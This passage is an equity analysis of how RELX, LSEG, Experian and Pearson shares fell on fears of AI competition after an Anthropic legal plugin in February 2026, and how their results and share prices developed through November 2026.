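Legal could cost shareholders more than this. RELX reports print separately, and some of its £177m print profit presumably comes from law books. Investors may also have paid a higher multiple for Legal because it was growing fastest. The loss would rise to about 19% if either all the print profit were legal or investors valued each pound of Legal's profit at 1.5 times a pound from the other divisions.

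Investors probably lowered their valuations of several RELX divisions that Tuesday, since few can have decided that LexisNexis was worth nothing. If they had halved their valuation of Legal, that would explain about 7 percentage points of the fall, and another 7 would have to come from the rest of the group. RELX's longer decline also supports this reading, because the company had lost almost half its market value in a year, far more than Legal could account for.

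Some analysts thought the market was wrong to expect AI to hurt RELX at all. Evans reports that Deutsche Bank called the company "a mispriced AI beneficiary" on 4 February and had a price target of 3,700p, 72% above the share price when Evans wrote. Bank of America's target of 4,500p was more than double that share price. The bearish case requires only that customers refuse to pay extra for the AI features behind much of the Legal division's growth, even if sales don't collapse.

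### LSEG

LSEG had total income of £8,986m in 2025, excluding fees that it collects mostly for other companies' data. LSEG's *Preliminary results for the year ended 31 December 2025* (2026) gives each division's growth, and Evans breaks down the £4.5bn that LSEG earned in the first half of the year.

| Division | Share of first-half income | Approximate first-half income | Organic growth in 2025 |
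|---|---|---|---|
| Data & Analytics | 44% | £2.0bn | 5.0% |
| Markets | 39% | £1.8bn | 8.9% |
| FTSE Russell (indices) | 10% | £0.45bn | 7.3% |
| Remainder, mainly Risk Intelligence | 7% | £0.3bn | 11.7% (Risk Intelligence) |

AI is little threat to LSEG's Markets division. A fund trades bonds on Tradeweb because other traders are there. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have also required banks to put many interest-rate swaps through a clearing house, which stands between the two sides and takes on the risk that one of them can't pay. LSEG owns one of the largest clearing houses, and a language model can't take on that role.

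The index business is also well protected. An AI model could pick a hundred large British shares, but a fund that has promised to track the FTSE 100 needs a licence for that index. To switch to another index, its managers would have to explain the change to investors and sell some of the fund's holdings.

Exchanges and indices together brought in 49% of first-half income. A 12.8% fall in the shares would mean that Data & Analytics lost 29% of its value, assuming that no other division lost value and that every pound of income was worth the same to shareholders. This is a rough estimate because divisions have different margins, but it implies a large loss for a division that was still growing.

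LSEG's Data & Analytics business includes terminals and data feeds. An analyst uses the Workspace terminal to find a company's debts or chart its share price, and an AI agent can do much of that work. LSEG could lose fees if customers decide they need fewer terminals. A data feed sends live prices into a bank's trading and risk systems. An AI model can't work out the current price of a bond from its training data, so somebody has to supply it.

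That supplier need not be LSEG, though. UBS acknowledged after the fall that LSEG's data was "not 100% proprietary". Much of it comes from other exchanges, and the news on Workspace comes from Reuters, which belongs to Thomson Reuters. In 2025, LSEG collected another £360m in fees that mainly cover such outside content. UBS still rated LSEG's collection of security prices the deepest and most complete in the industry. On that view, LSEG's advantage comes from gathering, cleaning and storing the prices, which would take a newcomer years, though Bloomberg has already done similar work.

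LSEG has responded by selling its data inside other companies' AI products. Its partners include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, and the data and software companies Databricks, Snowflake and Rogo. For example, if an analyst asks Claude to compare the borrowing of two airlines, Claude requests the figures from LSEG through MCP. LSEG supplies them if the analyst's employer has a licence, and Claude writes the comparison. LSEG keeps its licence fee even if the analyst never opens Workspace.

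The Microsoft relationship is older and broader. The two companies signed a ten-year partnership in 2022, when Microsoft also bought a stake of about 4% in LSEG, and they have since built LSEG products into Microsoft's office software. More than three years after the deal, UBS was optimistic about the AI agreements, but said that a meaningful recovery in the shares would still require evidence that LSEG could benefit from AI, raise its prices or make money from the Microsoft partnership.

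UBS saw value in the shares at 14 times forecast earnings for 2027. At Tuesday's closing price, that implies 2027 earnings of about 513p a share, compared with 420.6p in 2025, so UBS was expecting growth of roughly 10% a year. Evans gives the bank's price target as 1,100p, which is almost certainly a misprint, because it is only about twice forecast earnings and 85% below a price that UBS already considered attractive.

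### Experian

Experian had revenue of about $7.5bn in the year to March 2025, its last full financial year before the sell-off. Roughly two thirds came from North America. Businesses, which buy credit data and software, generate 73% of revenue, and consumers generate the other 27%.

Experian's credit records come from lenders. No general law in the United States requires a bank to report its customers' repayments to a credit bureau, but most large lenders do, because they want to know how new applicants have repaid other lenders. A bank typically sends a file each month with the balance, credit limit and payment status of every account. Experian adds each entry to the person's record, then sells reports to the next lender that person approaches.

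The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 allows a company to obtain a credit report only for certain purposes, such as a decision about a loan, an insurance policy or a job. It also forbids lenders to supply information they know is wrong. When a consumer disputes an entry, the bureau must normally investigate within 30 days. Bureaus must also remove most negative entries after seven years. In Britain, credit bureaus need authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority and must follow data protection law. British lenders have also agreed on a principle of reciprocity, under which a lender sees only the kinds of data it contributes.

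An AI developer that wanted to compete with Experian's credit bureau would therefore need the cooperation of thousands of lenders and would take on the same legal duties as Experian. Lenders have little reason to help a newcomer whose files start out empty. Equifax and TransUnion hold many of the same records as Experian, but they were competing with it long before Claude existed.

The software is easier to replace. Experian sells programs that help banks detect fraud, set credit limits and decide which applications to accept. A bank's engineers could use AI to write more of these programs themselves. But US law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, so a system that can't explain its decisions is a legal risk. Many customers buy the software together with the data, and a bank that wrote its own programs would probably still need Experian's records.

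Experian's consumer business is probably its most exposed. An AI assistant could compare credit cards and loans and send the customer directly to the lender, and Experian would lose its commission. Experian's advantage is that it can use the customer's credit record to show which lenders are likely to say yes. But US consumers have a legal right to a free copy of their report at least once a year, and they could give it to an assistant.

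If Experian's consumer business accounts for 27% of the company's value, as it does of revenue, the 6.8% fall in the shares is equivalent to losing a quarter of that business. Such a loss is conceivable if AI assistants become the usual way to shop for credit. But it would have nothing to do with contract review, and very little to do with the credit records that most of Experian's other products depend on.

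### Pearson

When the shares fell, Pearson had not yet published its results for 2025. Investors' most recent full-year figures were for 2024, when Pearson had sales of £3,552m:

- Assessment and qualifications brought in £1,591m, or 45%.
- University courseware brought in £826m, or 23%.
- Online schools brought in £489m, or 14%.
- English language learning, which includes the Pearson Test of English as well as courses, brought in £420m, or 12%.
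- Training and qualifications for the workplace brought in £226m, or 6%.

Candidates pay to take an exam with Pearson because an employer, a university or a government will accept the result. A nurse who revises with ChatGPT still has to pass an official exam to get a licence. Pearson also runs test centres, where staff check candidates' identities and watch for cheating. AI makes unsupervised coursework harder to trust, so it may increase demand for supervised exams. It also makes questions cheaper to write and answers cheaper to mark, which could help competitors. Duolingo already sells a cheaper English test that people take at home, although fewer governments accept it for visas.

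General models are a much closer substitute for courseware, because they can provide the explanations, practice questions and feedback that students buy it for. Chegg's loss of almost half its revenue shows how quickly students can leave. Pearson has more protection than Chegg did, because lecturers often choose the course material and set graded homework on Pearson's platform. Their students have to buy access even if they prefer to learn from Claude, but only while the lecturers keep choosing Pearson.

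Pearson is also exposed through hiring. If AI does more of the work that companies give to new graduates, fewer people will start careers in those fields, and fewer will pay for the degrees and certificates that lead to them. The legal plugin could affect Pearson indirectly in this way, because aspiring solicitors in England and Wales sit part of their qualifying exam at Pearson's test centres. A lasting fall in the number of trainee lawyers would cost Pearson some fees, but many other professions use the centres, and the effect would take years to appear in Pearson's sales.

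Pearson's exam fees depend on how many people take its tests, and that number could fall if employers hire fewer beginners. Its managers expect demand from people who retrain to outweigh this effect. Less hiring could add to that demand, since a person who can't find a first job in one profession may qualify for another. Pearson would suffer most if employers hired fewer beginners and also stopped asking for certificates.

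Pearson's profit is also more sensitive to price cuts than that of the other three companies. Its margin is 17.2%, so a 5% price cut across the company would reduce profit by 29% if costs stayed the same, about twice the effect at RELX. If each of Pearson's businesses is valued by its share of sales, the 7.7% fall in the shares on 3 February equals the value of a third of the courseware business.

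### Did the most exposed companies fall furthest?

The table ranks the four companies by their exposure to AI in general. The order is a judgement based on how much of each company's business has a close AI substitute and how well the rest is protected.

| Exposure | Company | Most exposed products | Best protected products | Fall on 3 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pearson | University courseware, language courses | Official exams | 7.7% |
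| 2 | RELX | Legal research and drafting, scientific search | Insurance and fraud data, exhibitions | 14.4% |
| 3 | LSEG | Workspace terminals | Trading and clearing, indices, live prices | 12.8% |
| 4 | Experian | Loan and card comparison, decision software | Credit records | 6.8% |

The more exposed companies fell further, with RELX first, then LSEG, then Experian, but Pearson's fall did not match its exposure. RELX and LSEG were similarly exposed, because each earns about half its money from businesses that AI barely affects. RELX was slightly more exposed because independent tests have shown that general models do well at the work its legal customers pay for.

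Pearson's rank is the most debatable. An investor who thinks that exams will stay valuable and that lecturers will keep assigning Pearson's material could rank it third, and the order of exposure would then match the order of the share price falls exactly. The sizes of the falls would still look odd. Pearson's courseware faces a direct and often free AI substitute, yet its shares fell less than one percentage point further than those of Experian, whose credit records have no AI substitute.

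## What did the companies do in the rest of February, and did it help?

RELX, LSEG and Pearson published their 2025 results in February 2026, and RELX and LSEG also announced larger buybacks. By the end of the month, LSEG shares were well above their price before the sell-off, and RELX, Pearson and Experian shares were within about 2% of theirs. The companies' announcements explain only part of this recovery. LSEG shares jumped on the day of its results, but RELX shares barely moved on its results day and then rose sharply on days when it had no news.

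### RELX's results on 12 February

RELX shares kept falling after the sell-off, losing another 3.9% on Friday 6 February and ending lower for the fourth week in a row, Reuters reported. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6 that week may have contributed, but the weekly falls began before the legal plugin was released.

By Wednesday 11 February, RELX's shares had fallen to about 2,014p, 22% below their close on 2 February. They were down 32% for the year, according to a Bloomberg report reproduced in Practice Source's *RELX Projects ‘Strong Growth’ and Works to Quell AI Concerns* (2026), which implies a price of roughly 2,960p at the start of January. About two fifths of the year's fall came before 3 February, two fifths on that day, and one fifth over the next six sessions.

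On 12 February, RELX (2026) reported underlying revenue growth of 7% for 2025 and forecast another year of strong growth. Underlying revenue grew 9% in Legal, 8% in both Risk and Exhibitions, and 5% in the scientific division, according to Bowman (2026) in *ii view*. RELX also raised its yearly buyback from £1,500m to £2,250m, of which it had already spent £250m. The buyback was worth about 6% of the company's market value, up from 2% in February 2025.

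RELX's chief executive, Erik Engstrom, said AI allowed the company to add functions to its products, launch new ones faster and keep costs growing more slowly than revenue. He also said AI had been driving the business "for well over a decade". That is less reassuring than it sounds, because for most of that time customers used this kind of AI within RELX's own products, and investors were now worried about AI that customers could buy from other companies.

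RELX's shares rose by as much as 4.9% in early trading, then lost nearly all of that gain. *RELX Performance Looks Positive* (Kantouar, 2026) reported that they were up 0.3% at 2,020p late that morning. They closed at 2,052p, up about 2%. Profit was in line with forecasts, but revenue of £9.59bn was 1% below the average analyst forecast, which may have limited the gain slightly. Dan Coatsworth of the investment platform AJ Bell, quoted by Prenesti (2026), said RELX had delivered what was needed on revenue, profit and dividends but had not fully reassured investors.

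### Why good results didn't settle the matter

RELX's 2025 results covered the year to 31 December, a month before Anthropic released the legal plugin, so they could not include any LexisNexis cancellations caused by it. A law firm that decided in February to leave might also keep paying until 2027 or 2028 under a multi-year agreement. Optimists and pessimists about AI could both have expected a good 2025, so neither had reason to change their minds when the results came out.

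The forecast for 2026 covered only one more year, and one year's payment is a small part of what a share is worth. In the earlier example, the share cost 25 times next year's payment. If that payment is 1, the price is 25. At a required return of 8%, a payment of 1 due in a year is worth 1 ÷ 1.08, or about 0.93, today, which is 3.7% of the price. If the company paid 10% more than expected next year and nothing changed afterwards, the share would be worth only 0.4% more. Results can move the price much further only if they change what investors expect in later years.

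RELX's profits met forecasts. Analysts at Morgan Stanley called the figures "much needed", but added that one good set would not resolve the debate about the sector. UBS kept its recommendation to buy the shares but cut its price target that day by 21%, from 4,570p in July to 3,600p, according to UBS's *Research Disclosures & Disclaimers*. The new target was still 75% above the closing price.

On Friday 13 February RELX rose 10% to 2,257p, the biggest gain in the FTSE 100, according to Sharecast News. Experian rose 5.4% that day without publishing results, and LSEG rebounded too, as Lakshmi reported in *Ftse 100 Marks Third*. Investors were evidently buying back the group they had sold ten days earlier. Some may also have taken a day to respond to RELX's results and buyback, which ING's analyst had said should help revive the shares.

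American inflation also came in lower than expected that Friday, which strengthened hopes of interest rate cuts. Lower rates can lift share prices by reducing the return investors require. But the FTSE 100 gained only 0.4%, so interest rates can't explain much of a 10% rise.

### Elliott buys into LSEG

On 11 February the *Financial Times* reported that Elliott Investment Management had built a significant stake in LSEG. Elliott, a New York fund manager with about $80bn of assets, is one of the world's busiest activist investors, which buy shares in a company and then press its managers to make changes that should raise the share price. The size of Elliott's stake was unclear, although UK rules require shareholders to disclose holdings above 3%, according to Reuters' *Activist investor Elliott builds LSEG stake to push for change, source says* (2026).

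Sharecast's *Elliott said to have built 'significant' stake in LSEG, shares spark* (2026) reported an early rise in LSEG shares that day, but they were slightly lower by mid-afternoon. Two days later they were up 5% from a four-year low, according to Jackson's *Stockwatch* (2026).

Elliott wanted LSEG to buy back more shares and to raise its margins, which were lower than those of its rivals. A week later Bloomberg gave more detail, which Dey (2026) summarised in *Elliott pushes for divestments, 5 billion pound buyback at LSE Group*. Elliott was asking for:

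- a £5bn buyback over the next year
- a review of LSEG's businesses, which include its 51% stake in Tradeweb
- operational improvements to raise margins
- a better explanation to investors of how LSEG could benefit from AI.

It was not asking LSEG to sell itself or spin off the stock exchange. RTÉ's *LSEG plans £3 billion buyback amid investor pressure* puts the buyback demand at $5bn, or only £3.7bn. Dey's figure is more likely to be right, because she also gives it in dollars, as $6.76bn.

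Elliott expected AI applications to increase demand for LSEG's data, so it was betting that other investors had misjudged the company. Some analysts agreed. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI analysis tools threatened only about 6% of LSEG's revenue, less than half the percentage of market value that LSEG had lost on 3 February alone. It put the threatened share of profit before depreciation lower still. Barclays also thought the fall in valuation had gone too far.

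Another shareholder, Stephen Yiu, who runs the Blue Whale growth fund, was less sure that LSEG's managers had a good plan. He wanted LSEG to separate the stock exchange, sell its Tradeweb stake and speed up its AI products with Microsoft.

### Anthropic's announcements in late February

New AI products continued to unsettle the market. London South East reported that shares in European asset managers fell sharply on 11 February amid fears of disruption. It also reported that European software and cybersecurity shares fell on 23 February after Anthropic released a security product, and that worries about AI hit London shares again the next morning.

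On Tuesday 24 February Anthropic announced partnerships with LegalZoom, Harvey and Intapp, as well as more plugins for large companies. This was closer to RELX's business than a security product, but RELX shares rose, whereas they had fallen on 3 February. According to RELX's notices for the two days, the company bought its own shares for between 2,205p and 2,315p on Tuesday and between 2,322p and 2,431p on Wednesday. The average price it paid was 6% higher on Wednesday.

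Investors may have been relieved that Anthropic was working with established suppliers. RELX's LexisNexis added the legal plugin to Protégé on the same day. But American software shares also rebounded that week, so RELX may have risen with them. Either way, an Anthropic announcement about legal work didn't automatically lower RELX's share price. If investors had been responding only to new evidence of competition, the February partnerships should have worried them at least as much as the original plugin.

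### LSEG's results on 26 February

LSEG announced its largest ever share buyback, of £3bn, to be completed by February 2027. It bought back £2.1bn in 2025. It forecast that organic income would grow by 6.5% to 7.5% in 2026, compared with an average analyst forecast of about 6.7%. It expected its EBITDA margin to rise by 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points, while analysts had expected 0.7, according to interactive investor's *ii view* of the results.

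LSEG's shares were up more than 6% at 8,276p on the morning of results day, according to City AM's *LSEG unveils biggest-ever buyback as firm fends off Elliott and AI threat*, and closed 9.1% higher at 8,500p, MoneyAM reports. Reuters' *LSEG investors welcome $4.1 billion buyback, eye more share-boosting moves* (2026) described the gain as almost erasing the month's AI-related losses. Measured by closing prices, it more than erased them, because 8,500p was 3.2% above the close on 2 February. The shares had still lost around 30% in the year before results day.

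The buyback can't explain the whole rise. A company that spends £3bn on its own shares has £3bn less in cash, so the remaining shareholders gain only if it buys the shares for less than they are worth. Suppose LSEG shares were worth 10,000p and the company could spend the full £3bn at Wednesday's close of 7,794p. It would get shares worth £3.85bn, a gain of £0.85bn. LSEG's market value rose by about £3.6bn on Thursday, more than four times that gain. Investors must also have become more confident about LSEG's profits, or about what its managers would do under pressure from Elliott.

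LSEG's chief executive, David Schwimmer, told journalists it was "verging on impossible" for AI to replicate the company's datasets. Scottish Financial Review's *LSEG plans further £3bn buyback, ups dividend 15.7%* reported that large financial institutions had signed long-term contracts worth £1.9bn for LSEG's data and software in the last quarter of 2025. Unlike RELX's revenue figures, these contracts are evidence about future revenue, because they commit some customers to paying for years. But customers signed them before Anthropic released its finance plugin, so they are weak evidence of how customers viewed it. Growth in the annual value of subscriptions was less encouraging, having slowed from 6.3% to 5.9%.

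### Did LSEG give Elliott what it wanted?

LSEG's managers denied that the buyback was a response to Elliott. Finance chief Michel-Alain Proch said the decision "had nothing to do" with when the board learned of Elliott's stake. Coatsworth was sceptical and thought LSEG was "in defensive mode".

LSEG might well have announced a buyback without pressure from Elliott, although Elliott's demand for one became public only two weeks earlier. LSEG was already buying back shares on a large scale, and companies often announce new programmes with their annual results. RELX raised its buyback by 50% that month, slightly more than LSEG's 43% increase, without a public campaign by an activist. A low share price gave both companies a reason to buy. Outsiders can't tell whether LSEG's buyback would have been as large without Elliott.

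LSEG's buyback was three fifths of the size Elliott had reportedly asked for. In a statement on 27 February, Elliott Management (2026) called the buyback and the plans to improve margins a "positive first step" and said LSEG could do more. Yiu told Reuters that people don't invest in LSEG for buybacks, saying "We want growth." He expected Elliott to return more forcefully if LSEG didn't deliver in the next few quarters.

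### Why LSEG's results moved its shares more than RELX's

RELX's shares also recovered, but later and less completely. They rose 4.6% on the day of LSEG's results to close at 2,525p, only 2.3% below their close on 2 February and 25% above their price the day before RELX's own results.

The two companies' shares reacted differently on results day partly because of what each reported. LSEG's forecasts for 2026 were better than analysts had expected. RELX promised "strong" growth, which analysts had already assumed, and its 2025 revenue was slightly disappointing. RELX's buyback was about 6% of its market value and LSEG's just under 8%, which is too similar to explain the difference. Elliott's presence at LSEG may have mattered more, because shareholders could hope for further changes even if they didn't trust the managers to make them.

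LSEG also reported at a better moment. When RELX published its results, the selling had only just spread to asset managers. Two weeks later, when LSEG reported, investors were buying back the shares they had sold. Experian rose 4.4% that day, nearly as much as RELX, again without publishing results of its own. In New York, Nvidia fell 4.1% the same day despite strong results, so investors were also becoming less enthusiastic about the companies expected to benefit from AI.

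LSEG gained a further 4.2% the next day, and Bank of America offered another explanation. It argued that the market had failed to separate software companies from data providers that work with AI agents, MoneyAM reports. If investors were starting to make that distinction, software shares should have recovered less. The software company Sage fits this pattern, though it is only one example. Its shares fell 14% over February, although it had reported 10% revenue growth in late January, according to Finsbury Growth & Income Trust's *Factsheet as at 28 February 2026* (2026). The trust's manager, Nick Train, thought LSEG's recovery owed as much to how well its executives defended the business against AI as to its results.

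### Pearson and Experian

Pearson published its results on Friday 27 February. Pearson (2026) reported underlying sales growth of 4%, although sales in pounds rose by less than 1%, to £3,577m. Adjusted operating profit rose 6% to £614m, and the company forecast £640m to £685m for 2026. It left its buyback at £350m. Munks (2026) reported that Pearson also named a new finance chief, Simon Robson of the broadcaster Sky.

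Chief executive Omar Abbosh told analysts, in Pearson's *2025 Full Year Results* (2026), that long-term trends were creating strong demand for what Pearson sells. He told Sandle (2026), in *Pearson says its AI delivers better grades, general AI does not*, that about 80% of profit came from assessments and online schools, and only around 10% from digital courseware, which investors thought most vulnerable. Measured by profit instead of sales, the 7.7% fall in Pearson's shares on 3 February was therefore equivalent to losing about three quarters of the courseware business.

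Abbosh also claimed that students learned better with Pearson's AI and that general AI could cause "cognitive atrophy problems". Even if that is true, it may not protect Pearson's sales. Chegg's losses suggest that a student with a deadline may not care much which product teaches better.

Pearson's shares were down 0.5% at 955p that morning and ended the day about 1.4% higher, according to Trading Economics' *The FTSE 100 Index Closes 0.75% Higher* (2026). They had regained almost 90% of their 3 February loss before the company published anything.

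Experian is the most useful comparison because it did little. Its financial year ends in March, so it had no annual results to publish, and it doesn't appear to have told investors anything about AI that month. It continued a buyback announced on 30 January, before the sell-off, and paid an average of 2,404p a share on 12 February, according to its notice. Two weeks later the shares closed at 2,778p, above their price before the sell-off. Results and buybacks may have helped RELX and LSEG, but Experian's shares recovered without a new buyback or a public defence.

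### Share price changes over February

The table starts from the close on Monday 2 February, the last before the sell-off. LSEG's final price is the official close. The other final prices are estimates, calculated by applying Trading Economics' percentage changes for 27 February to the previous day's prices. They could be wrong by about one percentage point, since Trading Economics gives LSEG's rise that day as 5.3% instead of 4.2%.

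| Company | Close on 2 February | Close on 3 February | Price on 27 February | Change since 2 February | Compared with the FTSE 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSEG | 8,234p | 7,180p | 8,860p | +7.6% | 2 points better |
| Experian | 2,740p | 2,555p | about 2,790p | about +2% | 4 points worse |
| Pearson | 969.6p | 894.6p | about 973p | about 0% | 5 points worse |
| RELX | 2,585p | 2,214p | about 2,565p | about −1% | 6 points worse |

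The FTSE 100 rose 5.5% over the same period, so only LSEG did better than the market. Over the whole of February, LSEG gained 9% and RELX was "modestly higher", according to Train's factsheet. LSEG was still 26% below its 2025 peak.

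## Have sales and share prices since then borne out the fear?

The companies' results up to November 2026 show no sign that customers were leaving in large numbers. LSEG, Pearson and RELX's legal division grew faster than in 2025. Experian's growth slowed, which it blamed on US mortgage lending. In the third week of November, RELX and LSEG shares were at least 15% above their price before the sell-off, and Experian's were slightly above theirs. But investors in February were worried about profits many years away, and the results are much weaker evidence about those.

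### What each view predicted

If customers were replacing these companies' products with Claude or another agent, subscription growth and renewal rates should have fallen. Margins should have fallen too, as the remaining customers bargained for lower prices. If AI was instead making reliable data more valuable, customers should have used more of it and revenue should have grown faster.

| Measure | If customers were leaving | If AI raised demand | What the companies reported |
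|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription growth | Slower | Faster | Slightly faster at LSEG and in RELX's legal division |
| Renewals | Weaker | Steady or stronger | "Strong" in RELX's legal division, with no renewal rate |
| Prices | Discounts | Increases | No direct figures |
| Margins | Lower | Steady or higher | Higher at RELX and Experian, and LSEG forecast a rise |
| Use of data by AI systems | Little effect on revenue | More use, then more revenue | Wide use at LSEG, with most of the revenue still to come |

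Sales of products with close AI substitutes are a better test of the fear than a company's total sales, which can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to AI. LSEG, for example, earns more when markets are volatile, and Experian earns less when high interest rates discourage borrowing.

### Faster growth in RELX's legal division

In its first trading update after the sell-off, on 23 April, RELX reported strong new sales and strong growth in revenue and profit, according to Alliance News' *Relx guides annual revenue, profit growth amid positive start to 2026* (2026). It gave growth rates for each division in July and October. The table compares them with those for the same periods of 2025, using figures from AJ Bell's *Relx sees ongoing positive momentum as hails underlying revenue growth* (2025), RELX's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026) and Koopman's *Relx defies AI disruption fears as growth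 holds firm* (2026).

| Underlying revenue growth | First nine months of 2025 | First half of 2026 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Scientific, Technical & Medical | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Risk | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Whole group | 7% | 7% | 7% |

Growth sped up in the legal and scientific divisions, the two that investors thought AI threatened most. Dorset (2026) made this point for the wealth manager Quilter Cheviot in *Relx brushes off 'SaaSpocalypse' with good first half as derating looks overdone*, on the day of the half-year results. Koopman described a "jump in sales growth" for the whole group, but the group's growth rate was the same as a year earlier. Growth in exhibitions slowed to 6% in the first half, partly because of disruption to travel from and through the Middle East.

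Underlying profit at RELX's legal business grew by 13% in the first half, faster than its revenue. If many law firms had won discounts, profit would probably have grown more slowly than revenue. The group's margin rose from 34.8% to 35.5%, according to RELX (2026).

Customers were also choosing the version of LexisNexis with AI built in. Chief executive Erik Engstrom told analysts in July that Lexis+ with Protégé made up about 90% of the value of new legal sales and roughly three quarters of the value of renewals. He said the number of users was growing faster than the number of institutions, and usage was growing faster still.

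RELX did not say what percentage of legal customers renewed, or how much of the growth came from higher prices. A publisher's revenue can grow by 10% while it loses small customers if the larger ones pay enough extra. Without the adjustments used to calculate the underlying figure, Legal's revenue grew by 9% at constant exchange rates, according to AJ Bell's *Relx eyes year of strong growth as half-year profit and sales climb* (2026). The group's revenue rose by just under 3% in pounds, to £4.87bn, a little less than the £4.91bn analysts had forecast.

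RELX buys AI from companies such as Anthropic, which charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. RELX sells Protégé for a fixed subscription, so heavier use raises its costs without immediately raising its revenue. Finance director Nick Luff said tokens made up less than 1% of RELX's total costs, though the bill was growing.

AI may have increased demand in the scientific division. Researchers submitted over 20% more articles to RELX's journals than a year earlier, which Engstrom attributed partly to tools that make researchers more productive. RELX published only 7% more because it accepted a smaller proportion. Engstrom also said that the number of active users of LeapSpace, RELX's AI workspace for researchers, had almost doubled between March and June. Some were on trials and others had moved from an older RELX product, so probably far fewer were new paying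 customers.

### LSEG's growth came mostly from trading

LSEG's total income grew organically by 8.8% in the third quarter, compared with 7.1% for 2025, according to its *Q3 2026 Trading Update* (2026). The company now expects growth of at least 8% for the year, up from the 6.5% to 7.5% it forecast in February. It also expects its EBITDA margin to rise by 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points.

Most of this had little to do with the fear about AI. The table shows roughly how much each division added to total growth, estimated by multiplying the division's growth by its share of income in the first half of 2025.

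| Division | Growth in 2025 | Growth in third quarter of 2026 | Approximate contribution to group growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | 8.9% | 12.5% | 4.9 points |
| Data & Analytics | 5.0% | 5.2% | 2.3 points |
| FTSE Russell | 7.3% | 10.2% | 1.0 point |
| Remainder, mainly Risk Intelligence | 11.7% | 9.8% | 0.7 points |

LSEG's Markets division accounted for more than half of the group's growth. LSEG attributed part of the division's strength to economic and geopolitical uncertainty, which makes investors trade more. If Markets had grown at its 2025 rate, the group would have grown by about 7.4%.

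LSEG's Data & Analytics division, the one most exposed to AI, grew by 5.2%, almost the same as in 2025. This suggests that customers were not cancelling Workspace terminals in large numbers. LSEG's three subscription businesses together grew by 6.6%, and the company expected them to grow about half a percentage point faster over the full year than in 2025.

Customers had started to use LSEG's data with AI. Of its 200 largest customers, 95% used at least one of its AI products, and more than two thirds of the top 50 had an MCP connection, through which an AI agent can request data. LSEG expects these products to contribute more to revenue "over time". So far, the adoption figures mainly show that large banks and funds want their agents to have LSEG's data, but not how much extra they will pay for it.

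### Pearson and Experian

Pearson (2026) reported on 22 October that its growth had accelerated in the third quarter and that it was on track to meet its forecasts for the year. Underlying revenue grew by 6% in the quarter and 5% over nine months, compared with 4% in 2025.

Pearson's total sales are a weak test because they combine exams with the more exposed university courseware. If courseware, 23% of sales in 2024, had shrunk by 5% while everything else grew by 8%, total sales would still have grown by 5%. The total is still evidence, at least for this year, against the fear that demand for exams would collapse because employers would hire so few beginners.

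Experian's organic revenue grew by 7% in the six months to September 2026 (Metcalf, *Experian unveils $500m share buyback as profits top $1bn*, 2026), down from 8% in the same months of 2025 (Experian, *Half-year results FY26*, 2025). On 18 November the company lowered its growth forecast for the year to March 2027 to between 6% and 7%, which implies growth of about 5% to 7% in the second half.

Experian blamed the lower forecast on higher US interest rates. When mortgages become more expensive, fewer people apply for one or refinance, so lenders buy fewer credit reports. Zonebourse's *Les analystes à l'achat sur Experian malgré le coup de frein* gave the same reason and reported that analysts still recommended the shares. Experian reported strong momentum in the rest of its business, and its margin rose by half a percentage point to 28.8%. AI therefore seems to have played little or no part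 in the lower forecast.

Experian's consumer business compares loans and credit cards, work that AI assistants could take over. The business's organic revenue in North America fell by 2% between April and June, according to Alliance News' *Experian leaves annual view unchanged after first quarter revenue rise* (2026). The main reason was the end of two large contracts to help victims of data breaches. Excluding those contracts, revenue grew by 3%, less than half the group's rate.

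Experian said credit card business was subdued because some lenders were cautious. Losing customers to AI assistants would also have weakened card business, so this explanation doesn't completely rule out AI. But personal loans and insurance, which Experian sells through the same marketplace, were growing well. If assistants were drawing people away from its app, those sales should have suffered too.

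### Share prices in November

The November prices below are the average prices that RELX, LSEG and Experian paid each day for their own shares, according to company notices. The RELX and LSEG notices cover 16 to 20 November, and the Experian notices cover 18 to 20 November. These averages differ from closing prices, but the difference is small compared with most of the price changes.

| Company | Close on 2 February | Close on 3 February | Daily averages in November | Change since 2 February | Change since 3 February |
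|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELX | 2,585p | 2,214p | 2,970p to 3,080p | +15% to +19% | +34% to +39% |
| LSEG | 8,234p | 7,180p | 9,572p to 9,856p | +16% to +20% | +33% to +37% |
| Experian | 2,740p | 2,555p | 2,829p to 2,881p | +3% to +5% | +11% to +13% |

The table leaves out Pearson, so it can't show whether the company with the closest AI substitutes recovered as well as the others.

In November, RELX and LSEG shares were both around 40% above their levels on 4 February, when RELX traded at 2,153p and LSEG briefly fell below 7,000p. Those were the lowest prices of early February, so measuring from them makes the recovery look larger. Someone who owned the shares before the sell-off had made less than half as much.

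The share price changes also include any rise in the wider market. The FTSE 100 gained 5.5% between the start of the sell-off and the end of February, which is more than Experian's shares had gained by November. RELX and LSEG had made much larger gains, but some of those may also have come from the market.

The recovery was uneven. RELX was worth £43bn according to its July 2026 overview for investors, down from £47bn just before the sell-off. Its share price must then have been below 2,500p, even allowing for buybacks. The shares rose on the half-year results, according to dpa-AFX's *RELX H1 Results Climb, Confirms FY26 Outlook; Stock Gains* (2026), and the company was worth £46bn in its August overview. By 22 October it was worth £51bn, according to Koopman. Much of RELX's recovery therefore came after it reported faster growth in the two divisions that investors were worried about.

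Experian did worse over the summer. Its forecast for the year disappointed investors on 16 July, and the shares fell to 2,554p, almost exactly their closing price on 3 February. Sharecast News' *Experian Q1 revenues grow on strong B2B momentum, organic revenue guidance disappoints* (2026) linked the fall to the forecast, which added to worries about competition in data and analytics.

RELX, LSEG and Experian were all still below their earlier highs. RELX's market value was roughly 30% lower than in February 2025, though it also had fewer shares. LSEG's share price was about a fifth below its 2025 peak. Experian traded at 3,428.5p in November 2025, according to AJ Bell's *Experian hails AI benefits as lifts annual guidance, hikes dividend*, and was about 17% lower a year later.

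### How much did buybacks help?

Buybacks made earnings per share grow faster than profit. RELX's adjusted net profit rose 7% at constant exchange rates in the first half, but its earnings per share rose 11%. At Experian, earnings per share rose 15% and operating profit rose 11%, and buybacks probably account for part of the difference.

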